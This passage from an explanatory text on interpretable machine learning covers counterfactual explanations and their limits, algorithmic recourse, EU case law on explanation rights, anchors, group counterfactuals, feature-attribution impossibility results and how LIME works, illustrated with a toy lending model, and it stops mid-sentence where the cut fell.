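In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) go further and argue that searching for whatever is easiest to change could conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race, and could persuade people that the outcome had been under their control.

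Limits that keep the advice realistic increase this danger. Suppose the toy lender required income minus debt to be at least 35, instead of 30, for anyone born in a certain town. An applicant from the town with an income of 44, a debt of 12 and savings of 10 has a margin of 32, which would have been enough if she had been born anywhere else. A method that keeps place of birth fixed, as sensible methods do, would return the explanation that she needed an income of 47. This is valid and actionable, but it doesn't reveal the rule about the town. An auditor who suspects such a rule should change only the place of birth and run the model again.

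### Beyond the altered case

A counterfactual also leaves open whether a larger change in the same direction would have the same effect. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to favour people who have spent two to four years in their current job, but not those who have stayed five or more. Someone who is told that two years would have been enough, and reapplies after five, will be rejected again. The toy lender is monotonic, meaning that more income never hurts an applicant, but A cannot tell this from her explanation.

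The desired output may also be too crude. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or rejecting applications, and the change that would get an applicant an expensive loan may be quite different from the change that would get her a cheap one. Barocas and colleagues point out that she may not realise her explanation concerns the expensive loan.

### An altered case without an equation

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that an altered case, even a correct one, is a poor explanation of a prediction.

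Their argument comes from the philosophy of science. According to an older theory, to explain an event is to deduce it from a general law and the facts of the case. In a standard counterexample, a man named John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so we can deduce that Jones won't, but the pills are not the reason. White and d'Avila Garcez prefer the philosopher James Woodward's theory, on which an explanation must give causes. The explanation needs an equation relating the outcome to its causes, together with the actual values of those causes. The equation must stay correct when somebody intervenes to change a cause, at least over some range. Counterfactuals, or what would have happened if things had been different, then follow from the equation.

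The causes of a prediction are the feature values. Near A, the equation is

s = income − debt − 30

and from it she can work out every combination of income and debt that would be enough. She can't go the other way and work out the equation from the number 42.

White and d'Avila Garcez say that altered cases leave out the relative importance of the causes, the form of each one's effect, and any interactions between them. In their example, a bank turns down Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, when $35,000 would have been enough. The model might ignore his salary until it reaches exactly $35,000, or he might need only $34,000 if he also enrolled on an MBA course, but he would get the same explanation either way. They ask the reader to imagine physicists offering altered cases as explanations instead of looking for the governing equations.

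Wachter and colleagues had already replied that their explanations are not meant to convey a model's internal logic. Even their small law-school network has 941 weights, and they cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in working memory. They restrict the explanation to the minimum that could alter the decision, so that people can use it without knowing how the model works.

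The two sides partly agree. White and d'Avila Garcez concede that an accurate equation may be too complex for a bank customer, who might do better with a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactual cases. But Wachter and colleagues list understanding as the first of their three aims, and the objection is strong on that point, because A can't predict from one altered case how the lender would respond to most other changes in her circumstances, let alone how it would treat anyone else.

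The equation also has a drawback, because for a complicated model it has to be estimated. White and d'Avila Garcez describe CLEAR, a method that fits an equation to the model's outputs near the instance and then checks it against real counterfactuals. In their example, changing a person's marital status to married moved the model's actual output to 0.57, while the equation estimated 0.61. There is a good case for giving users both numbers, so they can judge how far to trust the equation.

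Giving more altered cases is another way to supply what is missing. If A knew that either an income of 42 or a debt of 8 would have been enough, she might guess that the lender trades one off against the other. But Barocas and colleagues warn that enough such cases would reveal the whole model. With three features, three suitable points are enough to work out a flat piece of the decision boundary, so companies that want to keep their models secret are unlikely to offer many.

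### From features to actions

Barocas and colleagues argue that a change in a feature is not the same as an action, which matters because counterfactuals seem most useful as advice. Their main example concerns income and length of employment, and the numbers here are invented. A second lender scores applicants by taking their income in thousands and adding three points for each year in their current job, and it approves anyone who scores at least 61. An applicant who earns 45 and has been in his job for four years scores 57, so the lender tells him he needs an income of 49.

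- If he moves to a new job that pays 52, his length of employment drops to zero. His score is 52 and the lender rejects him, although he now earns more than the explanation asked for.
- If he stays for another year and gets a raise of 1, he scores 46 + 15 = 61 and the lender approves him, although he earns less than the explanation asked for.

The explanation didn't mention length of employment because that feature didn't need to change. He therefore had no warning to leave it alone, and may not have known that the lender considered it. The general definition of a counterfactual explanation requires everything else to stay constant, but this helps only people who know which other features the model uses.

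The distance function causes a related problem, because it scales each feature by its spread among the lender's past applicants, which has nothing to do with A. Suppose another lender used the same rule, but its applicants' debts had a spread of 12 instead of 4. Cutting A's debt by 4 would then be a distance of 0.33, less than the 0.40 for raising her income, and she would hear about her debt instead. Barocas and colleagues suggest that it would be more sensible to measure how much money, effort or time the change would take.

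The same change can be much harder for one person than for another. A raise might take one applicant six months of hard work, while another could get one by changing jobs tomorrow. To know how hard a change would be for each applicant, a lender would need to collect information about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because explanations meant to give people more control would require them to give up their privacy. If the lender doesn't ask, it has to guess, and it can then choose whichever valid explanation suits its interests, such as one that leads to the most profitable interest rate.

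Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which leaves part of this choice to the applicant. They also defend changing one feature while holding the others fixed. A counterfactual can help people check their data for mistakes, and for that purpose it is reasonable to treat the features as independent. If A earns 42 but a clerk typed 38, correcting the record changes only her income. The sentence about A's income is therefore much more useful for contesting the decision than for planning how to get a different one.

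### Changes that cause other changes

Causal models offer a way to improve the advice. They distinguish between observing and intervening, which *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both make the pavement slippery. If the farmer looks only at days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, those days will tend to come from particular seasons, with their own amounts of rain. If she sets the sprinkler to ten minutes herself, the season no longer affects how long it runs. The slipperiness of the pavement can therefore differ between the two cases, even though the sprinkler ran for ten minutes in both.

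*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) applies this to advice. As White and d'Avila Garcez summarise it, the paper treats what a person does as an intervention, which changes one feature and then everything that depends on it. The problem becomes

minimise cost(a) over all actions a with f(x after a) = y′

where a causal model determines what x looks like after the action.

Suppose A would need a car for a better-paid job, and each extra thousand of income would add 0.2 to her debt. At an income of 42, her debt would be 12.8. Her income minus debt would then be 29.2, and the lender would reject her again. She would need an income of 43, which comes with a debt of 13. Suppose instead that each extra thousand would let her pay off 0.25 of her debt. An income of 41.2 would then be enough. The ordinary counterfactual, an income of 42, is therefore too low in the first case and higher than necessary in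 the second.

White and d'Avila Garcez add that the true causal model is rarely known, as the 2020 paper acknowledges. Wachter and colleagues give this as a reason for doing without one. They consider it extremely challenging to build an accurate causal model even of a woman's age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and harder still to convey it to the public. Causal recourse therefore replaces the usually false assumption that features change independently with an assumed causal model that is difficult to check. It is still an improvement where the main dependencies are obvious, such as the one between a new job and length of employment.

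A causal model of the features doesn't settle whether the change would affect the actual outcome as well as the prediction. Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual explanation describes what a system believes, which need not reflect reality. Their example is someone who considers a person trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. He may be right that he would trust her less if she had another star sign, but that is no evidence of whether she is honest.

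The farmer's pavement is another example. Kaddour and colleagues note that treating the pavement as if it influenced the rain is perfectly adequate for purely statistical purposes. A model could predict rain from a slippery pavement. It would have predicted no rain if the pavement had been dry, but drying the pavement doesn't stop the rain. In the diabetes example, the model would have given one woman a risk score of 0.51 if her serum insulin had been 154.3. This is not evidence that using a drug to bring her insulin to that level would alter her risk of diabetes.

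People can also exploit this gap. A could borrow 15 from her sister the day before she applies, and the lender would approve her with savings of 25, although she would be no better able to repay. Barocas and colleagues treat such gaming as a special case of the mismatch between features and actions, since the lender had in mind a different way of reaching 25.

Good advice can also become outdated. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, describe people who do what an explanation recommended but are still turned down because the institution has since retrained its model.

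### Whether people understand the model better

Researchers have tested whether counterfactuals help people understand a model, with mixed results. A common design has a training phase and a test phase. In one such experiment, reviewed in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), participants first saw an app's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new cases. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations understood the app's predictions better than those who had seen causal explanations or none.

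The same review describes a carefully controlled study by van der Waa and colleagues, who used a simulated app that advised people with diabetes about insulin. Participants given counterfactual explanations or explanations by example were no more accurate on the test cases than those given no explanation, and they also followed the app's advice when it was wrong. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes what appears to be the same study, and adds that people who saw contrastive rules reported a better understanding of the system, even though their predictions were no better. It therefore argues against relying on what people say about their own understanding, which they tend to overestimate.

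*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) finds the same split in the wider literature. Counterfactuals consistently do better on subjective measures. On objective measures, Kuhl and colleagues (2023) and others found a benefit, but Riveiro and Thill (2021), van der Waa and colleagues (2021) and Warren and colleagues (2022) could not confirm one.

Its own experiment tested interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of a single point. For example, A might hear that any income from 42 to 60 would have been enough. Participants who saw intervals understood the model significantly better than a control group with no explanations. An interval supplies some of what White and d'Avila Garcez found missing, since it shows A that the approval doesn't disappear just above 42. However, explanations that helped people when shown alongside the model's prediction didn't necessarily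 enable them to reproduce its decisions by themselves.

Most of the tests ask people to predict the model's output for new cases. A counterfactual is one altered version of one case, so it gives little information about new ones, which makes these results less surprising. The tests provide less evidence about whether people can use a counterfactual to find a mistake in their data or to decide what to change.

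Some evidence also suggests that people find this kind of reasoning hard. *Features of Explainability* cites a study in which some users judged whether a recommendation would change if one input changed, while others predicted the recommendation from the inputs. The first group took longer, found their task more difficult, and made more errors. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that applicants will work out what the model would predict for cases slightly different from the one they are given.

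### What the law requires

American credit law has long required lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but the reasons need not identify the smallest change that would have reversed it. Barocas and colleagues explain that a lender must state the "principal reasons" for its decision, in practice no more than four. It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Official guidance from 1985 suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or of all applicants.

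This can give a different answer from a counterfactual. Suppose the people the toy lender barely approves have an average income of 41, debt of 11 and savings of 20. A's income is 3 below that group's average, her debt is 1 above and her savings are 10 below. Savings would come first in her list of reasons, even after dividing each difference by its spread, although her counterfactual changes only income. Barocas and colleagues see the American notice as closer to a justification and the counterfactual as closer to practical guidance.

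European law has changed since Wachter and colleagues concluded that it contained no binding right to an explanation. The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, changed it on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, there were clear signs that the information was false. The score disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led the company to treat her as unable to pay.

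The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of how the automated system worked and of the result it reached, so that they can state their view and contest the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, even if the calculation is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty.

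One paragraph comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. Under it, the Vienna court "could", among other things, find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This wording permits a counterfactual explanation but doesn't require one, and it covers more than the smallest change. Under the preceding paragraph, the person must also be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. A's counterfactual would probably fail that test by itself, because it mentions her income but not her debt or savings. A company that relies on counterfactuals would be safer if it also listed the data it used and described the effect of varying each item.

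CK's case also raised the problem that someone who can't run the model can't tell a valid counterfactual from an invented one. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to CK, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not order this, but held that a company that claims such information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had, as a general rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the regulation. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to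 alert its members to the judgment.

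## Why explanations of single cases do not describe the whole model

An extra 4 in income is enough to get applicant A approved. If applicant B follows the same advice, her income rises from 20 to 24, but her income minus her debt reaches only 22, and the lender rejects her again. B's explanation, that she needs 1 more in savings, doesn't help A either.

A's explanation covers only A and some altered versions of her. Many models make the same predictions for all of these but different predictions for other people. The four lenders below would give A the same explanation, because under each rule her closest approved version has an income of 42 (measured by L1 distance, with the change in each feature divided by that feature's spread). Applicant C has an income of 60, a debt of 40 and savings of 5.

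| Lender's rule for approval | A with savings of 18 | B with savings of 25 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income minus debt at least 30, or savings at least 25 (the toy lender) | Rejected | Approved | Rejected |
| Income at least 42 | Rejected | Rejected | Approved |
| Income plus half of savings at least 47 | Approved | Rejected | Approved |
| Income from 42 to 49 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

A can't tell from her explanation which of these lenders she is dealing with. To apply the explanation to anyone else, she has to assume something about the model.

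### Assumptions that let an explanation transfer

The strongest common assumption is that the model is linear. In a linear model, a given change adds the same amount to everybody's score, so a change that is enough for A is also enough for everyone who scores at least as high. If the search minimised plain L2 distance, the whole decision boundary can be worked out from a single explanation, because the closest change is then proportional to the weights. A's change of income +2 and debt −2 gives weights in the proportion 1, −1, 0 and a boundary through an income of 40 and a debt of 10, so the rule would be "income minus debt at least 30". This is only half of the toy lender's actual rule, and anyone who took it for the whole rule would wrongly predict that B fails with savings of 25.

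Monotonicity is a weaker and often more believable assumption. Suppose A knows that more income, more savings and less debt never hurt an applicant. The lender must then approve everyone with an income of at least 42, a debt of at most 12 and savings of at least 10. It must also reject everyone with an income of at most 38, a debt of at least 12 and savings of at most 10. All of this is true of the toy lender, but neither group includes B, who has less income than A but also less debt and more savings. Such mixed comparisons become more common as the number of features grows.

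One can also assume a limit on how fast the score changes (a Lipschitz condition). For the toy lender, changing any feature by 1 moves the score by at most 1. A's score is −4, so the lender rejects everyone whose features differ from hers by less than 4 in total. This conclusion covers only people very similar to A, and it requires her score, which her counterfactual doesn't include.

Someone who can run the model can test whether an explanation of one case also applies to others. *UniCoMTE* (2025) does this for a classifier of electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It finds a counterfactual for one misclassified recording, then makes the same substitutions in all the other recordings with the same type of error. The explanation's coverage is the share of those recordings that the model now classifies correctly. This figure applies to the recordings tested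 and might be different for another hospital's patients.

### How far people extend an explanation

People often assume, without noticing, that an explanation of one case also holds for others. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who sets out to follow her counterfactual and assumes it will still be valid when she is two years older. It is also natural to assume that applicants with similar backgrounds should make similar changes. Both assumptions may be false for a complex model.

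A user study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), found the same tendency in practice. Participants who understood well what an explanation stated still over-generalised it. Their confidence matched their accuracy on what the explanation stated, but they were overconfident about what it left unspecified, especially when it gave the importance of features or described the model's architecture.

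People can also fail to generalise from an explanation that does apply to other cases. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed, and then had to predict its output on new examples. They did only slightly better than random guessing, and explanations didn't help. This was true even for a linear model of word counts, where a word's weight is the same in every text. So even when an explanation is mathematically guaranteed to transfer, users may not be able to apply it to a new case.

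### Anchors

An explanation would be safer if it stated which cases it covers. LIME, an earlier method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, doesn't do this, and their paper *Anchors* (2018) starts from that weakness. In the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader may then expect "not" to be positive in other sentences too. An anchor is a rule whose conditions the instance satisfies and under which the model almost always gives the same prediction. Here the anchor is that the sentence contains both "not" and "bad". If either word is missing, the rule doesn't apply, and the reader knows she has no basis for a prediction.

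Two numbers describe an anchor A for an instance x, and both depend on a distribution D of altered cases:

precision(A) = share of cases z from D satisfying A for which f(z) = f(x)

coverage(A) = share of all cases from D that satisfy A

Suppose that 400 of the toy lender's last 1,000 applicants had an income below 30, and that 380 of those also had savings below 25. For applicant B, the rule "income below 30 and savings below 25" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 38%. The shorter rule "income below 30" has a precision of 95% and a coverage of 40%. Both rules meet the 95% precision that Ribeiro and colleagues require, so they would choose the shorter one because it covers more people, although it is wrong about 20 of them.

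The search begins with an empty rule, which covers everyone, and tries adding each possible condition. To estimate a rule's precision, it draws altered cases that satisfy the rule and runs the model on them, drawing most of them for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates, adds another condition to each, and continues. It returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach the required precision with high probability.

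Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors with simulated users on three types of model, using data on incomes, reoffending and loans. The anchors' average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. A simulated user who applied LIME's weights to every new case was right only 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. But the average anchor applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of the test set, depending on the model and data.

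They then asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs on new cases and answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The last two columns of the table are for a model that answers questions about a photograph.

| What the students had seen | Incomes: correct | Incomes: attempted | Reoffending: correct | Reoffending: attempted | Photograph: correct | Photograph: attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
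| No explanation | 54.8% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 63.5% | 61.5% | 39.8% |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 71.5% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 24.6% | 93.0% | 31.9% |

Over-generalisation is clearest with the photograph, where students attempted nearly twice as many predictions after a LIME explanation as before and got a slightly smaller share right. The reoffending data are less favourable to anchors. Students with one LIME explanation were as accurate as those with an anchor and attempted more than twice as many cases, but a second LIME explanation reduced their accuracy to 72.9%. On the income data, accuracy was 87.4% with two anchors, slightly below the 89.9% with two LIME explanations. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few participants, but students with anchors consistently declined to predict more often.

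Anchors work worst near the decision boundary, where almost any change alters the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model places in the higher income class with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor needs nine conditions, including his race, sex, age range and occupation, and it covers hardly anyone else. People also can't tell from an anchor how to get a different decision. If B earned 31, she would no longer satisfy "income below 30", but the lender would still reject her.

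### Changes shared by a group

A counterfactual can have a wider scope if the same change must work for several people. The smallest change that gets both A and B approved is income +4 together with savings +1, at a distance of 0.48 (L1, with each feature divided by its spread). Alone, A needs a change of only 0.40 and B only 0.08. The joint change requires each applicant to make one change she doesn't need, so the explanation is no longer irreducible for either of them.

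*GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with an example of two people and a straight boundary, where the best shared action is not the best one for either person. It judges a set of actions by their number, their effectiveness (the share of rejected people for whom at least one action works), and the average effort they require of those people. Collecting the best change for each person and keeping a few of them can miss the best set, because the best shared action may not be among those collected.

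The main algorithm first sorts the rejected people into many small clusters and finds several different successful actions for the average member of each. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters that are most alike in their members' features and their actions combined. This can group people with different circumstances who need the same change. When the number of clusters falls to the limit, the algorithm keeps the action that works for the most people in each cluster.

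In one test, a neural network scored applications for home-equity credit, and each method could use at most four actions. *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) describes the measure of change, which divides each feature's range into ten equal bins and counts how many bin boundaries a person has to cross. The new algorithm's actions worked for 99.9% of rejected applicants, who had to cross 11.2 bin boundaries on average. Fast AReS, an older method, worked for only 12.2%, with an average of 1.0. Its average is low partly because it leaves out everyone the method fails to help, and the people it does help tend to be close to approval already.

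In 39 of 72 comparisons with rival methods, GLANCE was at least as good on both effectiveness and cost, and better on one of them. A rival beat it by the same standard once. The outcome may depend on the data, because *Unifying Perspectives* reports that GLANCE performed poorly on a data set called Digits, while the paper's own method reached perfect validity on nearly every data set tested. Each paper's results favour the method it introduces, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

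*GLOBE-CE* (2023) looks for a shared direction of change and lets each person go as far along it as she needs, instead of requiring everyone to make a change of the same size. If the direction is two units of income for every unit of savings, A needs income +4 and savings +2, and B needs income +2 and savings +1. The average distance drops from 0.48 to about 0.43. Kavouras and colleagues object that this amounts to a separate action for every person, so the summary is less simple than it appears.

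Shared counterfactuals require more change than individual ones, by an amount that varies between data sets. *FACEGroup* (2024) compares its group counterfactuals with individual ones from FACE, the method that looks for routes through real cases. The group versions required only slightly more change on several data sets, but the gap was wider on COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, where few routes involved only small changes.

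Shared counterfactuals might still be worth using if they helped people see a pattern. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, got the idea from dairy farmers, who often saw several similar cows with the same predicted illness and wanted one explanation for all of them. Their method takes five similar cases, generates a counterfactual for each, and finds which features change most often. It then takes values for those features from real cases in the other class, tries them in all five, and keeps the values that change the most predictions. For example, three people with different working hours might all hear that the model would have put them in the higher income class if they had worked 50 hours a week.

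Warren and colleagues tested this on 207 people, who studied 40 predictions with explanations and then predicted the model's output on 40 new cases. Average accuracy was 81.6% with individual counterfactuals, 83.9% with group counterfactuals, and 83.2% with group counterfactuals plus a hint that the person belonged to a group. The largest difference is about one question in 40, and the three conditions did not differ significantly overall. They did find a significant upward trend across the conditions and describe the improvement as "modest but definite", which is generous. The trend test assumed that the hint would help most, but participants who received it scored slightly lower than those who saw group counterfactuals without it. Participants were already about 80% accurate while studying, which left little room to improve.

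### Summaries of many explanations

Another approach is to keep explanations local and show the user a well-chosen set of them. Explanations picked at random tend to repeat one another, so Ribeiro and colleagues use submodular pick, which chooses the anchor that covers the most cases, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining cases. For one model of reoffending, a random anchor covered 4.8% of test cases on average, while ten chosen anchors covered about half. One anchor for that data set predicts rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. Counterfactuals for white defendants might not reveal this use of race.

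The ten rules leave the other half of the cases without an explanation. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same case. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, because every anchor has high precision and the selection favours rules with little overlap. They suggest alerting the user if it happens.

Mapping the whole input space would cover the regions that explanations of single cases leave out. Becker, Burkart and colleagues, in *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*, divide the space into boxes by halving the range of every feature, then run the model on a few random points in each box. If all the points get the same class, the box gets that label; otherwise the method divides it again. A counterfactual for any instance can then come from the nearest box with a different label. But each division turns one box into 8 with three features, 4,096 with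 twelve, and 32,768 with fifteen, so the method becomes impractical at around 12 to 15 features. The random points can also miss a small region of another class, so even a finished map may contain errors.

### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

All of these methods have the same trade-off, which the toy lender illustrates. Suppose 10% of its applicants qualify through their savings alone.

| Explanation | Conditions | Agreement with the lender | Applicants covered |
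|---|---|---|---|
| Income minus debt must be at least 30, stated only for people close to A | One | 100% | Few |
| The same rule, stated for everyone | One | 90% | All |
| Income minus debt must be at least 30, or savings at least 25 | Two | 100% | All |

The full rule is the best choice here because it needs only one more condition. If a model has thousands of conditions, the full rule is too long for anyone to use as an explanation, so a usable explanation has to leave some of it out.

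Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, studied this trade-off for surrogates. In one example, a decision tree with seven leaves agreed with a complicated model on 92% of points across the whole input space. They argue that within a smaller region, a tree of that size could agree more closely, or a simpler tree could agree equally well. In a small enough region, even a very simple surrogate is accurate, but its explanation covers too little of the input space to be of much use.

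They also trained a neural network on points in two interlocking crescents and fitted linear surrogates around one instance. Each surrogate was trained on 2,000 points drawn evenly from a ball around the instance, with a different radius for each surrogate. As the radius grew, the surrogates generally agreed less with the network. One feature's weight was negative in the smaller balls, counting against the predicted class, but positive in the largest. A user who applied the local explanation to the whole model would therefore have had the feature's effect backwards.

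### What feature attributions allow one to infer

Feature attribution methods give each feature a number for its share of the output. Two of the most widely used, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, calculate these numbers by comparing the instance with a baseline, which may be the whole training set or a single reference input such as a black image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that this comparison can make the numbers useless even for questions about the instance itself.

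Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

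Completeness alone causes the problem when there is only one feature. Suppose two models both score an applicant with an income of 38 at 0.4 and the baseline, an income of 60, at 0.6. By completeness, income's attribution must be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 in both models. In model P, the score rises steadily to 0.5 at an income of 48 and reaches 0.6 at 60. In model Q, it falls to 0.3 at 48 and then climbs to 0.6 at 60. A raise of 5 increases the applicant's score under P and lowers it under Q, but she can't tell from the attribution which model is scoring her.

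The general result needs two assumptions. The baseline must include some values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. The possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Then, for any behaviour near x and any attribution value, some model has both. One can construct it by keeping a model's behaviour near x fixed and changing its behaviour farther from x until the average over the baseline gives the chosen attribution value.

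Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls with income near x. Call her sensitivity the lowest probability, over all models in which it falls, that she correctly answers "falls", and her specificity the corresponding figure for models in which it rises. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "falls" gives 0 and 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature affects the output at all near x, so an attribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

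This is a worst-case result, and training might produce models for which attributions work well. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and used attributions to answer both kinds of question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. This suggests that the theorem matters in practice, although the networks were fairly small.

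Simpler tasks escape it. If the model is linear, attributions recover its behaviour exactly. If the question concerns only a tiny change, the gradient answers it. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs, provided that there is a limit L on how fast its output can change. To find out whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, n random trials never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with a probability of at least

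1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten features that can change together, a similar guarantee requires about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) disputes that simplicity solves the problem. It proves a different impossibility result, in which attributions to single features fail on extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also shows that attributions to groups of features can succeed. It criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering only negative results, but this criticism overlooks their guarantee for repeated trials.

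The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, which fits its weights near the instance and is not complete in the required sense. In the experiments on tabular data, LIME and methods based on gradients sometimes did much better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but in many other cases they were no better than guessing. On images, every method was close to chance.

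## Local surrogate models and what counts as near

What counts as "near" in LIME depends on several choices that don't appear in the finished explanation, and changing one of them can reverse the sign of a weight.

### LIME step by step

Suppose a spam filter gives the message "Claim your free prize today" a spam probability of 0.9, and a user wants to know why.

1. LIME first describes the message in simplified features that a person can understand. For text these are on/off switches, one for each word, even if the filter itself uses something less readable. For an image, each switch stands for a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and switching it off turns the patch grey.
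2. It makes altered copies by switching off words at random, such as "Claim prize".
3. It runs the filter on every copy and records the output. "Claim prize" might get 0.7.
4. It gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original message.
5. It fits a weighted sum of the switches to the recorded outputs. Errors on the closest copies cost the most, and a penalty keeps the number of words small.
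6. It shows the user the coefficients of this sum. A coefficient of +0.3 for "free" means that, in the surrogate, including the word raises the spam probability by 0.3.

Ribeiro and colleagues write this as an optimisation over a family G of simple models:

minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) over all g in G

where L = Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(b))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, b is its list of switches, D is a distance function and σ is the kernel width. A copy identical to x has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ has 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has 0.02. Ω measures the complexity of g. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate with more than K words, which limits the explanation to K words. Finding the exact optimum is impractical, so they choose the words with Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit the chosen words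 by least squares. According to its documentation, LIME's software instead defaults to ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any, and selects the features in a separate step.

Computing time depends mainly on how long the model takes to run. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies, took under three seconds on a laptop, while an image classifier took about ten minutes. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the method's many variants, cites versions for graph neural networks, survival models and health data recorded over time.

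Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the switches may be unable to express what the model does. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of grey patches can show that the tone was responsible. Second, the model may curve so sharply around the instance that no weighted sum fits it. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user.

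### Sampling from the whole dataset

An applicant's income can't be deleted like a word in a message, so for tables of numbers LIME's software by default divides each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training cases. If the boundaries for income are 30, 40 and 50, applicant A's switch stands for "income between 30 and 40" and is on for every copy whose income falls in that range. To make a copy, the software picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a number from a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin.

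These copies cover the range of the whole dataset. Applicants A and B have little in common, but their copies would come from the same distribution. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) notes that the software also draws each feature independently. If applicants with high incomes usually have high debts, the copies lose that pattern. If users turn the binning off, the source code, *lime tabular*, draws from a bell curve centred on the average of the training data, unless they also change a setting to centre it on the instance.

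Only the weights make the result local, and the default weights are remarkably even. The code measures distance by the switches, so a copy that differs from x in k bins is at a distance of √k. For d features the kernel width is 0.75√d, and the code takes the square root of the kernel above, which gives a weight of

exp(−k / (2 · 0.75² · d)) = exp(−k / (1.125d))

For the toy lender's three features, the width is about 1.3 and the weights are as follows.

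| Features in a different bin from A | Share of the copies | Weight of each copy | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.00 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 14.1% | 0.74 | 19.8% |
| 2 | 42.2% | 0.55 | 44.3% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 0.41 | 32.9% |

Together, the copies that share none of A's bins have eleven times as much influence on her explanation as the copies that share all of them. Adding features doesn't help, because the width grows with the number of features and the lowest possible weight stays at 0.41. With ten features, only about one random copy in a million shares all of the instance's bins, so a run with 5,000 copies will usually contain none.

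### One curve with opposite slopes

A model with a single feature shows how the size of the region can affect the explanation. Suppose the model's score is f(x) = x³ − 3x and the instance is x = 0, which scores 0. As x increases, the score rises to 2 at x = −1, falls to −2 at x = 1, and then rises again, reaching 2 at x = 2.

Now fit the best straight line to all the points between −h and h, with equal weights. By symmetry the line passes through zero, and its least-squares slope is

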